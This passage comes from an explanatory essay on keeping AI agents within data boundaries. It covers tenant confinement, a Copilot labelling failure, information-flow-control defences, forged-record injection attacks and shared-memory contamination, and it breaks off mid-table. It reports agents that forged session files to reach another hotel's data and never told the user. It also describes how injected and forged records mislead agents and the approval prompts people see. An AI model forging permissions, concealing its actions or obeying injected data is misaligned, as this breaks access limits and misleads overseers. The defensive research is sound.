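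The answers in these 26 trials are leaks only if the session was supposed to handle one hotel. The user was allowed to see both hotels and asked for a comparison, so many companies would call the answer good service. The researchers deliberately chose an innocent-looking request, because no detector can tell from its wording whether the person behind it has a legitimate reason. At the accounting firm, the same sentence could come from a partner preparing a report or from a document that client A sent in.

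Without the parameter, no tool call that named another hotel succeeded. Agents attempted such calls in at least 24 of the 56 pretext trials. The true count may be higher because some agents connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface where a valid call couldn't name a hotel, so any attempts they made weren't logged. Although the calls failed, information still leaked in 12 of the 56 trials.

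### Twelve forged permissions

In the experiment, the server read an ordinary text file to determine which hotel each session was for. Many of the agents had a *shell*, a tool for running commands on the computer, that could also write files. In 11 of Gemini's 13 trials and one of GPT-5.4-mini's 13, the agent got the server to use a file that named the other hotel, then called the permitted tool again. In none of these trials did the agent mention this in its answer to the user.

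The researchers' first detector looked for session files in unexpected places, and it caught five of the 12 cases. In the other seven, the agent had edited the file it was given, so the file's location looked normal. The researchers found these cases only by checking which hotel was active at each call.

Some agents also used a session file from a neighbouring trial. The server identified callers by their session file, so its log attributed these agents' calls to the wrong agent. One Claude trial appeared to have obeyed an injection because another agent had used its file. A company that relies on such a log to investigate a leak could also blame the wrong agent.

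The hotel company's real system replaces the text file with a signed credential, which an agent can't alter without invalidating the signature. The live server rejected all seven kinds of missing, expired or altered credentials that the researchers tried. But if an agent reads another session's valid credential and presents it as its own, the signature will still be correct, so the credentials have to stay where the agent can't read them.

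The researchers expected shell access to explain the forgeries, since the two models without a shell had not forged anything. To test this, they ran Claude without the parameter in 15 trials with a shell and 15 without, and found no leaks. An agent must be able to write files to forge one, but having that ability doesn't mean it will. A firm can still decide whether its assistant gets a shell, but not how the next version of the model behaves.

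### Zeros from models that had already resisted

The prompt rule had the best total, with no leaks in 33 trials, but it was tested only on Claude and GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 had declined every pretext without it. The same models also leaked nothing in 28 trials with the parameter removed. All 12 forgeries came from models that were never tested with the prompt rule.

Claude leaked in 18 of 18 trials without the rule and in none of 18 with it, which shows that the rule can work. But with only 18 trials, the true leak rate under the rule could be as high as about 18%. The trials also used a polite request from the user, which is easier to refuse than text that an attacker has refined against this rule.

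The 0 of 108 result for overt injections has the same weakness. The researchers take it as evidence that the interface enforces the boundary, but they again tested only Claude and GPT-5.6, which had leaked in none of 56 trials with the tenant parameter and no protection. Zero leaks was therefore the likely result even if the protections did nothing. The researchers also write that the interface blocks the forbidden read whatever the model does. This is wrong for half the design, because the agents with the prompt rule still had the tenant parameter, and the server would have allowed the read. Trials with Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini, which obeyed many of the same injections when unprotected, would have been a much better test.

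The argument for removing the parameter depends instead on the tool's definition. An engineer can read it and confirm that no input selects a hotel, and no wording of an attack can add such an input. The experiment mainly shows that agents may look for another way in once the tool refuses.

### The whole entitlement, or the client in hand?

The preprint states its security goal as *scope confinement*. Whatever sequence of tool calls the attacker causes, the returned rows must satisfy

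Rows(calls) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(*t*), over all *t* ∈ *E*(*p*).

The right-hand side is Reachable(*p*), the set that made the tenant parameter dangerous. A server that correctly checks the parameter meets this goal, because it never returns data the user isn't entitled to. None of the 26 reads was a failure by this standard, but the experiment's standard was stricter and allowed only reads from the hotel the agent was working for.

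In the trials without a parameter, the session covered one hotel, but in the company's design the credential covers everything the user may see. If a tool has to work on one of several hotels, the agent first selects the hotel through another tool, and the server checks that selection against the user's entitlement. An injection could steer that selection too, which brings back the original problem. The researchers acknowledge that their goal doesn't confine a session to its intended tenant, and that their log can't distinguish a query for the wrong hotel from a correct one if the user is entitled to both.

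The accounting firm could close this gap by narrowing the credential before the model runs. The partner would pick client A on an ordinary screen, and the login service would issue a credential that covers only A's records and the template library. The assistant could then reach only one client's data instead of 50, even if an attacker controlled it completely. If the partner later wanted to compare A with B, she would have to open a separate session covering both. Some partners will find this annoying, and the firm will have to resist giving them a permanent session for all clients.

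Three of the preprint's four authors work for Fandaqah, the company that runs the system, and they offer outsiders cleaned-up data only on request. Their test on the live system used only one user's entitlement. To their credit, they report that they had to retract some earlier claims about speed. Anyone can check the argument about the tenant parameter without trusting them, but the figures from the hotel database need an outside test.

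### Correct labels and a skipped check

A boundary outside the model can also fail without an attacker. For several weeks in early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails that companies had correctly marked as off limits to it.

An administrator can write a *data loss prevention* policy that stops Copilot from using anything employees have labeled "Confidential". According to Microsoft, Copilot may still list a labeled email as a source, but doesn't use its contents. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the policy working in a test after the error was fixed. When asked about an invented "Project Bunny", Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose its contents.

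During the failure, Copilot Chat ignored the rule for emails in two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. According to the service advisory, which Windows Central quotes, the affected emails had a label and a policy was in place. Microsoft blamed a "code issue", tracked as CW1226324, but has not explained it in detail. Copilot's route to those two folders seems to have lacked a working check, since other folders don't appear to have been affected.

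According to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft logged the problem on February 3 and began deploying a fix within three hours. A week later, it said the problem had started on January 21. Office 365 for IT Pros takes this as the day customers first complained, while The Stack says it is unclear whether the date refers to the complaints or to a faulty update. If customers first complained that day, the fault may be older.

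The alert attracted little attention for two weeks, perhaps because its first version described Copilot only as "improperly summarizing email messages". On February 19, the fix had still not reached some customers. Tony Redmond of Office 365 for IT Pros called the failure embarrassing. Confidential messages end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder should have been an obvious step.

### Already authorised to see it

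ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* also quotes Microsoft's reply: "This did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." The user had written the emails. Microsoft added that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", although Copilot hadn't behaved as intended.

The first part of the reply is plausible. Copilot searches with the permissions of the person who asks, and no report shows anyone reading a colleague's email through this fault. But the exclusion rule is meant to apply even when that person has permission. The employee may read her own confidential email, but her company still doesn't want Copilot to use it, perhaps because she might paste the summary into a document for others. Another reason is that the same context window could contain a stranger's email with planted instructions,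 as in EchoLeak. Copilot wasn't applying the policies to the two folders, so they were intact only in the sense that nobody had changed their settings.

Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations. There is no evidence that a particular customer was harmed, but no public account rules it out.

Microsoft's defence resembles the hotel server's entitlement check. In both cases, the user had permission to see the data, but a narrower limit on what the assistant should use had failed. Permission protects little if it is too broad. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains that many employees can open far more files than anyone intended, through old links, neglected groups and sites shared with the whole company. Most of these files used to stay private because they took effort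 to find. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". He also says he has seen many cases in which agents revealed information to employees who should not have had access, though he gives no figures and Zenity sells security for agents.

### Every path to the same email

Copilot's exclusion rule did not meet Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation even when it worked as documented, because some paths to the same data had no check.

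In the July 2025 preview, Microsoft warned that Copilot would refuse to summarise a labelled document in the chat window but would summarise it if the user asked from inside the document. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025) gives a likely reason: each app is responsible for checking the policy itself. The rule for emails, also introduced in 2025, applies only to emails sent since January 1 of that year (Microsoft, 2025), so it does not protect older confidential emails even if they are correctly labelled.

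Until spring 2026, the rule covered only files in Microsoft's cloud storage. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains that the service looked up each label through the file's cloud address, so it could not find the label of a file on a laptop. Microsoft changed this by having the Office app read the label and pass it to the service. This covers more files, but the service then depends on the app to report the label correctly.

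Microsoft's documentation from April 2026 lists further gaps. The rule doesn't cover calendar invitations, and Copilot doesn't check for sensitive data in files that users upload directly into a prompt. Policy changes may not take effect for up to four hours. In November 2026, Information security and compliance's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* reported that the policies were expanding to Cowork, another Copilot product.

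Each of these limits may have a reasonable technical explanation. Still, an administrator who writes "Copilot may not use confidential items" would have to know all of them to predict what Copilot will do. Every new app or storage location is another place where programmers have to remember the check. If a product has ten such places, and each has an independent 2% chance of missing the check, the chance that at least one of them misses it is

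1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

The accounting firm could avoid this by sending everything through one gate before it enters the context window. The gate would check the label on each text, whether it comes from a sent email, a spreadsheet or a memory note, and block it if the label is missing or the session may not use it. The assistant must also have no other way to fetch text. If its own account can open the mailbox directly, a programmer in a hurry will eventually write a feature that does so. It would be safer to do what the hotel researchers recommend for databases and have the storage system itself withhold the data, so that a query returns nothing if a programmer forgets a check.

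A bug in a single gate affects every source at once, but a single gate is easier to test. The firm can put a labelled document about an invented project in every folder and app, ask the assistant about the project after each update, and check whether any of the contents come back. Testing only the inbox would have missed the Copilot fault. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) recommends this kind of test for emails and documents.

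The gate uses existing labels to decide what the assistant may read. When the assistant writes a reply based on three emails with different labels, the reply is new text and has no label yet. Unless another part of the system labels it, the gate will have nothing to check when a later session requests it.

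## Can labels follow data through an agent?

A reply based on three emails can take its label from those emails. The runtime knows which texts it has put in the context window, so it can compute the join of their labels (the least restrictive label that respects all of them) and attach it to whatever the model writes next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, build an agent around this idea. Their basic algorithm runs alongside the usual cycle of model and tools:

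1. Each tool attaches a label to the data it returns.
2. The runtime adds the data to the context window and updates the context's label to the join of its old label and the new one.
3. When the model requests a tool, the runtime gives the request the context's label.
4. A *policy engine*, which is an ordinary program, compares that label with the rule for the tool and either runs the tool or refuses.

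The final check does not involve the model, so a planted instruction cannot change the result, however it is worded. Each request gets the label of the whole context because any text in that context may have prompted the request.

Two rules provide most of the protection. The action rule lets a tool with real consequences, such as one that makes payments, run only if the context is trusted. The reader rule lets a tool send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

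### One web page

Suppose an employee asks the accounting firm's assistant to check this year's filing deadline on the web and then send client A its draft accounts by email. The label on each piece of data lists the clients who own it and shows whether the firm trusts its source.

| Event | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|
| The employee's request arrives | ({ }, trusted) |
| The assistant reads the web page | ({ }, untrusted) |
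| The assistant opens A's draft accounts | ({A}, untrusted) |
| The assistant asks to send the email | ({A}, untrusted), which the policy engine checks |

If the page contained a planted instruction and the assistant now tries to email the accounts to a stranger, the reader rule blocks the email, but it would allow one to A's own address. The action rule blocks both, because the page could have made the assistant change a figure or attach the wrong draft.

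The firm can require a message to pass both the action rule and the reader rule, or let it through if it passes either one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) accepts either for tools that send data out. That suits a personal assistant, because if nothing untrusted has entered the context, the user probably wanted the message sent. It is a poor choice for keeping customers' data apart. A session that has opened A's and B's ledgers may count as trusted because the firm wrote both. If the model then puts B's figures in A's letter by mistake, the letter passes the action rule and nothing checks whether A may see them. The firm needs to apply the reader rule to every message.

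Checking the context's current label can miss a leak when a tool reads and sends in a single call, for example by fetching a ledger and emailing it. The context may contain nothing confidential before the call, so the check would allow the email. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the label that the context would have after the call.

### A session that can no longer act

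As in the systems Denning described, the context's label never becomes less restrictive. After the assistant reads the web page, the action rule blocks it from posting A's hours to the billing system or moving an appointment, even if the page was harmless. Letters from clients are also untrusted, and reading them is most of the assistant's job. If one text in ten is untrusted and a task needs ten texts, the chance that the context stays trusted is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data can never clear such a block.

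Costa and colleagues measured how the label checks affect task completion on AgentDojo, a widely used test with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o and no attack under way, a basic agent completed 84% of tasks on average across the four environments. Adding the label checks reduced the average to 42%. In the Slack environment, the completion rate fell from 93% to 20%.

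### Variables the planner does not read

Their remedy, FIDES, keeps text with restrictive labels away from the *planner*, the model that chooses the next tool. If a tool's result would make the context's label more restrictive, the runtime stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the planner may see an email's sender, if the mail server has confirmed the address, but not the body.

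Say the employee wants to send a partner a summary of A's latest letter. The planner requests the letter, and the runtime stores the text as *letter*. The planner then calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise *letter*, and the runtime stores the result as *summary*. Finally, the planner requests that *summary* be sent to the partner, and the runtime replaces the name with the stored text just before the email goes out. The planner chose the tool and the recipient without reading any text from outside the firm. The policy engine can therefore require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message.

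This doesn't work if the next step depends on what the letter says, as in "if A asks for a meeting, book one". The second model can then return an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one option from a short list. The planner reads only that answer. If it is yes, the planner has the second model extract the date and names into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar. The yes or no is still untrusted, but a rule may allow it because one bit leaves little room for an instruction.

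The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES recovered about a fifth of the performance lost to the checks. It did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks, where the rules allow many tools in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled the variables better. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks and beat the basic agent with checks by 16 points overall. Some failures were correct refusals, since several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is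 what an injection would need.

Without checks, the basic agent fell to 152 attacks, while none succeeded against FIDES with checks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none actually breached the policy. With the variables but no checks, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and continuing.

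### A program written before the data arrives

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), fixes more of the plan in advance. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program for the task. For the summary, the program would fetch A's latest letter, have a quarantined model summarise it, and then send the result to the partner. An interpreter runs the program line by line. It records which values each new value depends on and checks the policy whenever the program calls a tool (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026). The summary depends on the letter, so it inherits the letter's label regardless of what the quarantined model wrote.

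An injection in the letter can't add a line to the program, because the program already exists when the agent reads the letter. For the same reason, the privileged model can't revise the program after seeing a result. If the letter is about something unexpected, the agent can't respond to it.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. In its strict mode, which also tracks influence through the program's decisions, CaMeL completed 36.5% of tasks, compared with 86.5% for an agent without added defences. The standard injections no longer showed how much protection CaMeL added, because the model had learned to ignore them and they succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the undefended agent.

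CaMeL does even worse on open-ended work. *AgentDyn*, a 2026 test with 60 shopping, software and everyday tasks, requires agents to react to what they find. According to *AutoDojo*, *AgentDyn* reported that CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model. *AutoDojo* didn't repeat the test because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies written for each group of tasks. *AgentDyn* concludes that nearly all defences that look almost perfect on older tests struggle with its tasks, so the problem isn't limited to CaMeL.

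Newer systems still have the agent write a program, but let it write more than one. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, in which a plan can send chosen results and their labels back to the model so that the model can write the next plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent and 10% fewer AgentDyn tasks. Stanley and colleagues ran CaMeL with the older GPT-5 because CaMeL performed much worse with the newer model.

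These results make GAAP look slightly better than it is, because the tests assumed that the user approved every disclosure. GAAP also protects only confidentiality, so a web page could still make it file the wrong figure. Tasks took an average of 188 seconds instead of 28, and running both tests cost $80.78 instead of $28.25.

GAAP logs everything it has disclosed to each outside party and puts the old labels back on whatever that party returns. This matters for any firm whose data passes through other companies' systems. Suppose the assistant files A's tax return and later downloads a confirmation that repeats A's turnover. A label based only on the source would mark the confirmation as the tax office's data, but GAAP restores A's label.

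Two other designs settle the plan early. ACE checks an abstract plan before it fills in the concrete steps, and isolates the parts that carry them out. *SPA* (2026) tested agents that plan first, with and without label checks on data flow, to separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of labels. With planning alone, the agent completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. Adding label checks cut successful attacks to zero and completed tasks to 29.0%. When the agent had to plan in abstract terms and then match each step to a real tool, it completed 14.1% of tasks without label checks and 6.7% with them.

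### Taking fewer labels

In 2024 Siddiqui and colleagues proposed *permissive propagation*, which doesn't assume that every text influenced the answer. It looks for a smaller set of texts that produces a similar answer, generates the answer again from that set alone, and gives it only that set's label. If the assistant has read a web page and A's letter but needs only the letter for its reply, it can generate the reply again from the letter alone, and the new reply won't carry the page's label.

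Generating the answer again matters because the new answer doesn't draw on the page. The page could still have a little influence, because it was present when the method chose which texts to keep. RTBAS, a 2025 system by Zhong and colleagues, combined label checks with two ways of estimating influence, one using the model's attention weights and the other using another model's judgment. Both estimates are guesses, and an attacker who writes one of the texts can influence them. If an estimate leaves out a label, the protection is only probable, not guaranteed.

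Changing the rules can help more than changing how labels spread. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used one system to enforce two policies on AgentDojo. With FIDES's policy, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks and 0.6% of attacks succeeded. With a policy based on where each piece of data came from, it completed 62.5% of tasks and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. Without either policy, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. On this test, completing nearly twice as many tasks looks worth a 0.3-point rise in successful attacks, but the attacks were fixed, so the test doesn't measure how often an attacker who had studied the looser policy would succeed.

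### Asking a person, or sending out a branch

Kolluri and colleagues object to the way researchers measure these losses. Researchers count a task as failed when FIDES refuses an action. But a company that runs an unprotected agent usually has someone approve its important actions, and researchers don't count those approvals against the agent. Kolluri and colleagues suggest counting how many approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. On AgentDojo, even basic label checks cut that number by up to a third without reducing the tasks completed, because the policy engine can show that many actions are safe.

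Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES by telling the planner what the labels and rules are, so that it can avoid steps the policy engine would refuse. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, endorsing the email lets the agent do all ten after one question, whereas approving each action separately would take ten questions. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks with no human help.

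Endorsing the whole list at once also gives an attacker more opportunity. If the tenth job is a planted instruction and the user doesn't read that far, the agent carries it out with trusted status. A firm should probably require separate approval for payments and for anything sent to another client. Kolluri and colleagues similarly leave out general permission to release private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the particular message.

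GAAP stores the user's answers to permission questions. In a run of 100 tasks, this reduced the questions from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. At the accounting firm, "A's accounts may go to A's director" would be a good answer to store, but it should expire when the director leaves.

APPA avoids some questions by creating a *branch*, a temporary copy of the session. If the assistant needs to know whether A's letter mentions a deadline, the branch reads the letter, takes on its restrictive label and returns one answer from a fixed list. The runtime then discards the branch, and the main session keeps its own label and text. The branch could still return the wrong answer, because its model has read the letter, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether to trust such answers. Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes, in which APPA completed 64.2% to 91% of the tasks. No attack succeeded in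 the 1,320 attack episodes that APPA protected. This result depends on the policies chosen for the tests, and the corresponding author works for Archestra, a vendor.

### A theorem and its conditions

FIDES guarantees less than noninterference, the standard under which nothing A does changes what B sees. For confidentiality, it guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which stops the agent from copying secret data to places where an outsider can read it. The outsider may still learn something from the agent's choice and order of tools. For example, if B receives a reminder only when A has not filed, B can infer from the reminder that A has not filed. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

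Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove noninterference for agents written in a small programming language. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language made only of functions, with labels and with commands that prompt a model, copy a conversation and clear it. Take two programs *e*₀ and *e*₁ that differ only in data that an observer at level *k* may not see, written *e*₀ ∼ₖ *e*₁. If both programs finish, with results *V*₀ and *V*₁, then

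*e*₀ ∼ₖ *e*₁ implies *V*₀ ∼ₖ *V*₁.

The results look the same to the observer, and so do the conversations. At the accounting firm, somebody could replace all of B's records and run the same program again, and A would see no difference.

The proof also has to cover Denning's case of information that travels through a program's decisions. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program tells the model "set x = true" only if a secret is true. Marking the conversation as secret when the program sends that message is not enough, because if the secret is false, the program sends nothing, the conversation stays public, and the model's old value of *x* reveals that the secret is false. The language therefore stops any program that tries to add to a public conversation because of a secret. Stopping a program can also reveal information, but the theorem doesn't cover this because it compares only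 runs that finish.

The theorem also doesn't cover every program that inspects labels, because a label that depends on a secret can reveal that secret. It holds if programs never test labels, if they use only one label besides the default, or if they test labels in two restricted ways. In the first, the program stops when a label is too restrictive. In the second, the test returns an answer that has its own label. A firm with 50 clients needs many labels and has to check them, so its checks would have to take one of these two forms.

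Garby and colleagues assume that a model always gives the same response to the same conversation, which commercial services don't ensure. They also assume that all data is already in the program, but the firm's assistant reads live websites and mailboxes. They think the language could handle outside data but haven't proved it. They modelled one CaMeL example and didn't run AgentDojo. The theorem is still useful because Debenedetti and colleagues offered no proof for CaMeL and because it identifies the kinds of label check that are safe to use, but it doesn't establish whether the firm's data is labelled correctly.

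### Right checks on wrong labels

If a tool labels a stranger's text as trusted, every later check will work as designed and still let the text through. The FIDES experiment avoided this problem by using the test's attacks to set the labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the attacks used it. Every field that carried an attack was therefore labeled correctly from the start. This is a fair way to test the policy engine, but an accounting firm has to label its mailbox without a list of future attacks.

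Confidentiality labels also depend on guesses. Costa and colleagues assumed that an email's readers were its sender and recipients, though someone may have shared it more widely. They mention that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted if it passes an injection classifier. Adaptive attacks beat most such filters in Nasr and colleagues' study, so a firm that did this would again be relying on a fallible filter.

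A flow that the policy permits can also cause harm. In the summary example, A's letter could make the second model write a false or empty summary. The runtime would label it untrusted and deliver it to the partner, as the rule allows. The label protects the partner only if she sees it and checks the letter herself. GAAP had a similar failure without an attacker. In one AgentDojo task, its plan used the second model to find the latest email about resetting a password. The model picked one from an unsafe sender, and the rest of the plan used that email.

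### Counting the bits

Each typed answer carries little information, but the information accumulates over many answers. An answer with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so 20 yes-or-no answers carry up to 20 bits, enough to identify one number among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If an outsider can see the results, 20 questions of the form "is it above this amount?" are enough to reveal a director's salary of up to about £1 million to the nearest pound.

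The same count applies to influence. If the assistant takes one yes-or-no answer from each of ten letters and acts on it, someone who writes all ten can choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 courses of action. That person is limited to steps the planner was prepared to take, but even one bit of influence is too much if it answers the question "has the partner approved this refund?"

FIDES includes the answer's type in its label, so a rule can accept a yes or no and refuse free text. But combining two yes-or-no types gives another yes-or-no type, so a context with 20 such answers has the same type label as a context with one. The firm would have to limit the number of questions separately. Costa and colleagues didn't test any of this on AgentDojo, because they ran FIDES without forcing the second model's answers into fixed types.

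### Forged records

Defences against injection usually try to stop a model from treating data as instructions. Choi and colleagues describe an attack, *agent data injection*, that instead makes the model treat untrusted data as trusted data. For example, when an agent opens an email, the tool returns a record containing the sender's address, which the mail system supplies, and the body, which the sender writes. The attacker writes a body that imitates the structure of such records, and the model reads part of it as a second email from a sender the attacker made up.

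A rough imitation of a field boundary can fool a language model, because the model infers from patterns where a field ends. Ordinary software follows exact rules and would not be fooled. At the accounting firm, client B could send a document that the model reads as a letter from B followed by a note from the partner approving a refund. A filter that looks for instructions would find none in the document, and the assistant would still be doing the job the employee gave it.

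Choi and colleagues tested six standalone models. The forgeries succeeded in 31 to 43% of cases with data in a common record format, and in 33 to 100% with web pages. They then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against GPT-5.2 with various defences.

| Defence | Forgeries that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| A filter for injected instructions | 50.0% | – |
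| A second model that judges each action | 45.4% | – |
| A plan fixed in advance (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% | – |
| Random tags on the real field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL without label checks | 25.0% | – |
| CaMeL with normal label checks | 23.1% | – |
| Rules on each tool's inputs (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict label checks | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL without label checks shows why hiding text from the planner isn't enough. The quarantined model read the forged record and extracted the wrong value, which the program then used. Label checks should have caught this, because any value extracted from an email body is untrusted. The design was sound, but in normal mode the checks mostly failed. Choi and colleagues traced this to a missing line of propagation code, which caused the label to be dropped whenever the quarantined model extracted a value, and they reported the bug.

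Strict mode stopped all 108 forgeries, which is the best evidence so far that labels can stop an attack that filters and fixed plans miss. But strict mode also left the agent unable to do most of its work. Choi and colleagues had extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer to the user, and they warn that complete policies are much harder to write outside a test.

Random tags add less overhead. The runtime adds an unpredictable code to the name of each real field, so the attacker can't copy it. This stopped forgeries that had to imitate a particular field, but it didn't stop fake entries in a list that the agent read as a whole. For example, an assistant adding up a client's transactions would still include a forged one.

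The attacks also worked on real products, including Claude in Chrome and the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one attack, the text of a proposed code change made the agent act as if it had already inspected the code and recommend merging a malicious change. The agents asked the user for approval first, but they based their explanation on the false history, so the change looked safe. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

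This matters for any design that asks a person to step in when a check fails, because the attacker can influence the explanation that person reads if the model writes it. The policy engine should write the explanation from the labels, which would show that the note "from the partner" came from B's document.

### What companies can use now

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the first uses of this approach in products, most of them optional or experimental. GitHub's Model Context Protocol server, which connects agents to code repositories, can now label its results if the customer turns this on. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has an experimental setting that keeps a label for the whole context and checks it before certain GitHub tools run. The setting doesn't yet cover all GitHub tools or support other servers. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents,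 includes a security module with hidden variables and a quarantined model, as in FIDES.

The GitHub labels mark data from a public repository as public and untrusted, and data from a private one as private and trusted. This stops a known attack in which a stranger posts a request in a public repository and an agent answers it with code from a private one. Once the agent has read both the request and the private code, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy blocks it from posting in public. But employees also paste outside text into private repositories, and that text would be labeled trusted.

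Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't supply them. For each tool, somebody has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that carries labels from inputs to outputs, and write or choose a policy. An accounting firm with 40 tools would have to do this 40 times and keep it all up to date. Microsoft wants to add labels to the protocol so that tool developers can supply them, but the protocol's community hasn't agreed on a proposal yet.

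Another of its examples involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his unread emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco the second. Anything the agent writes after reading both has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking Alex. Without the label, the agent might simply have given Marco a helpful answer.

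## What goes wrong when users share memory and nobody attacks?

Suppose Alex's agent saves a note about quarterly sales when his session ends. If the runtime stores the note without its label, Marco's session next week may find it and give him figures Alex would have held back. An ordinary question from Marco is enough to cause this, and it can happen wherever one person's sessions write to a memory that another person's sessions read. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GateMem*, point out that most tests of agent memory assume a single user, which leaves the shared assistants of hospitals, workplaces and households little studied.

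### From one session to the next

When an employee of the accounting firm finishes a task, the runtime saves a record of it in a shared store, where it remains after the session ends. The record may be the whole conversation, a summary or the program code that the assistant used. When a new request arrives, the runtime retrieves the records that match it best and puts them in the context window. The model reuses them in its answer, and the runtime may save that answer to the store too.

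Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe the cycle with three functions. If user *u* makes request *x* and the agent responds with *y*, the store changes from *S* to

*S*⁺ = *W*(*S*, *u*, *x*, *y*).

When another user *v* later makes request *x*′, the response is

*f*(*v*, *x*′, *R*(*S*⁺, *v*, *x*′)),

where *R* selects the records and *f* is the model with its tools. Both *W* and *R* receive the user's identity, so a developer could save it with each record and check it at each retrieval. Many developers do neither.

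A record that was true when the runtime wrote it can be false when the model reuses it. Sometimes the world has changed. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of one agent that updates a customer's shipping address while another keeps retrieving the old one. In other cases, only the reader has changed. If client A's director likes figures in thousands, the assistant may save "report figures in thousands" without noting whom the rule is for, because everyone in that session already knows. The next reader then takes it for a general rule.

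An agent can also reinforce its own records about a user. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent repeats or presupposes something about the user, and the user's reply then strengthens the stored profile.

### What "last year" means

Yang and colleagues call the harmful kind of reuse *unintentional cross-user contamination*. In their main example, three hospital employees share an agent that answers questions about patient records. User A asks it to count last year's patients. The agent takes "last year" to mean the previous calendar year and correctly answers 0. User B asks the same question but specifies the past 12 months, for which the correct answer is 2. The agent stores this exchange. When user C asks for last year's patients without defining the term, the agent applies B's definition and answers 2. C has no reason to doubt the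 answer because it is plausible.

To measure how often this happens, they ran each later task with and without the earlier user's record in the store:

*y*⁻ = *f*(*v*, *x*′, *R*(*S*, *v*, *x*′)) and *y*⁺ = *f*(*v*, *x*′, *R*(*S*⁺, *v*, *x*′)).

A run counts as contaminated if the added record made the response worse. The count covers only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the record, so the agent's ordinary mistakes don't inflate it.

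The researchers wrote the earlier users' 34 conventions by hand, paired each with up to three later tasks, and ran every pair three times. They tested 25 of the conventions on EHRAgent, which queries two public databases of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU, and stores each question with the code that answered it. They tested the other nine on an agent in a simulated Slack workspace, where all users share one running conversation.

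The conventions fall into three types. Semantic contamination changes what a term means, as with "last year". Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wanted a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero" for a dashboard, and a later user who needed the number got "nonzero" instead of 1. Procedural contamination changes the method. One user asked for the most frequent medical procedures, counting each patient once, and a later user who wanted every procedure counted got a ranking that also counted each patient once.

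| Dataset | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | All types | All types, with records cleaned before storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% | 41% |
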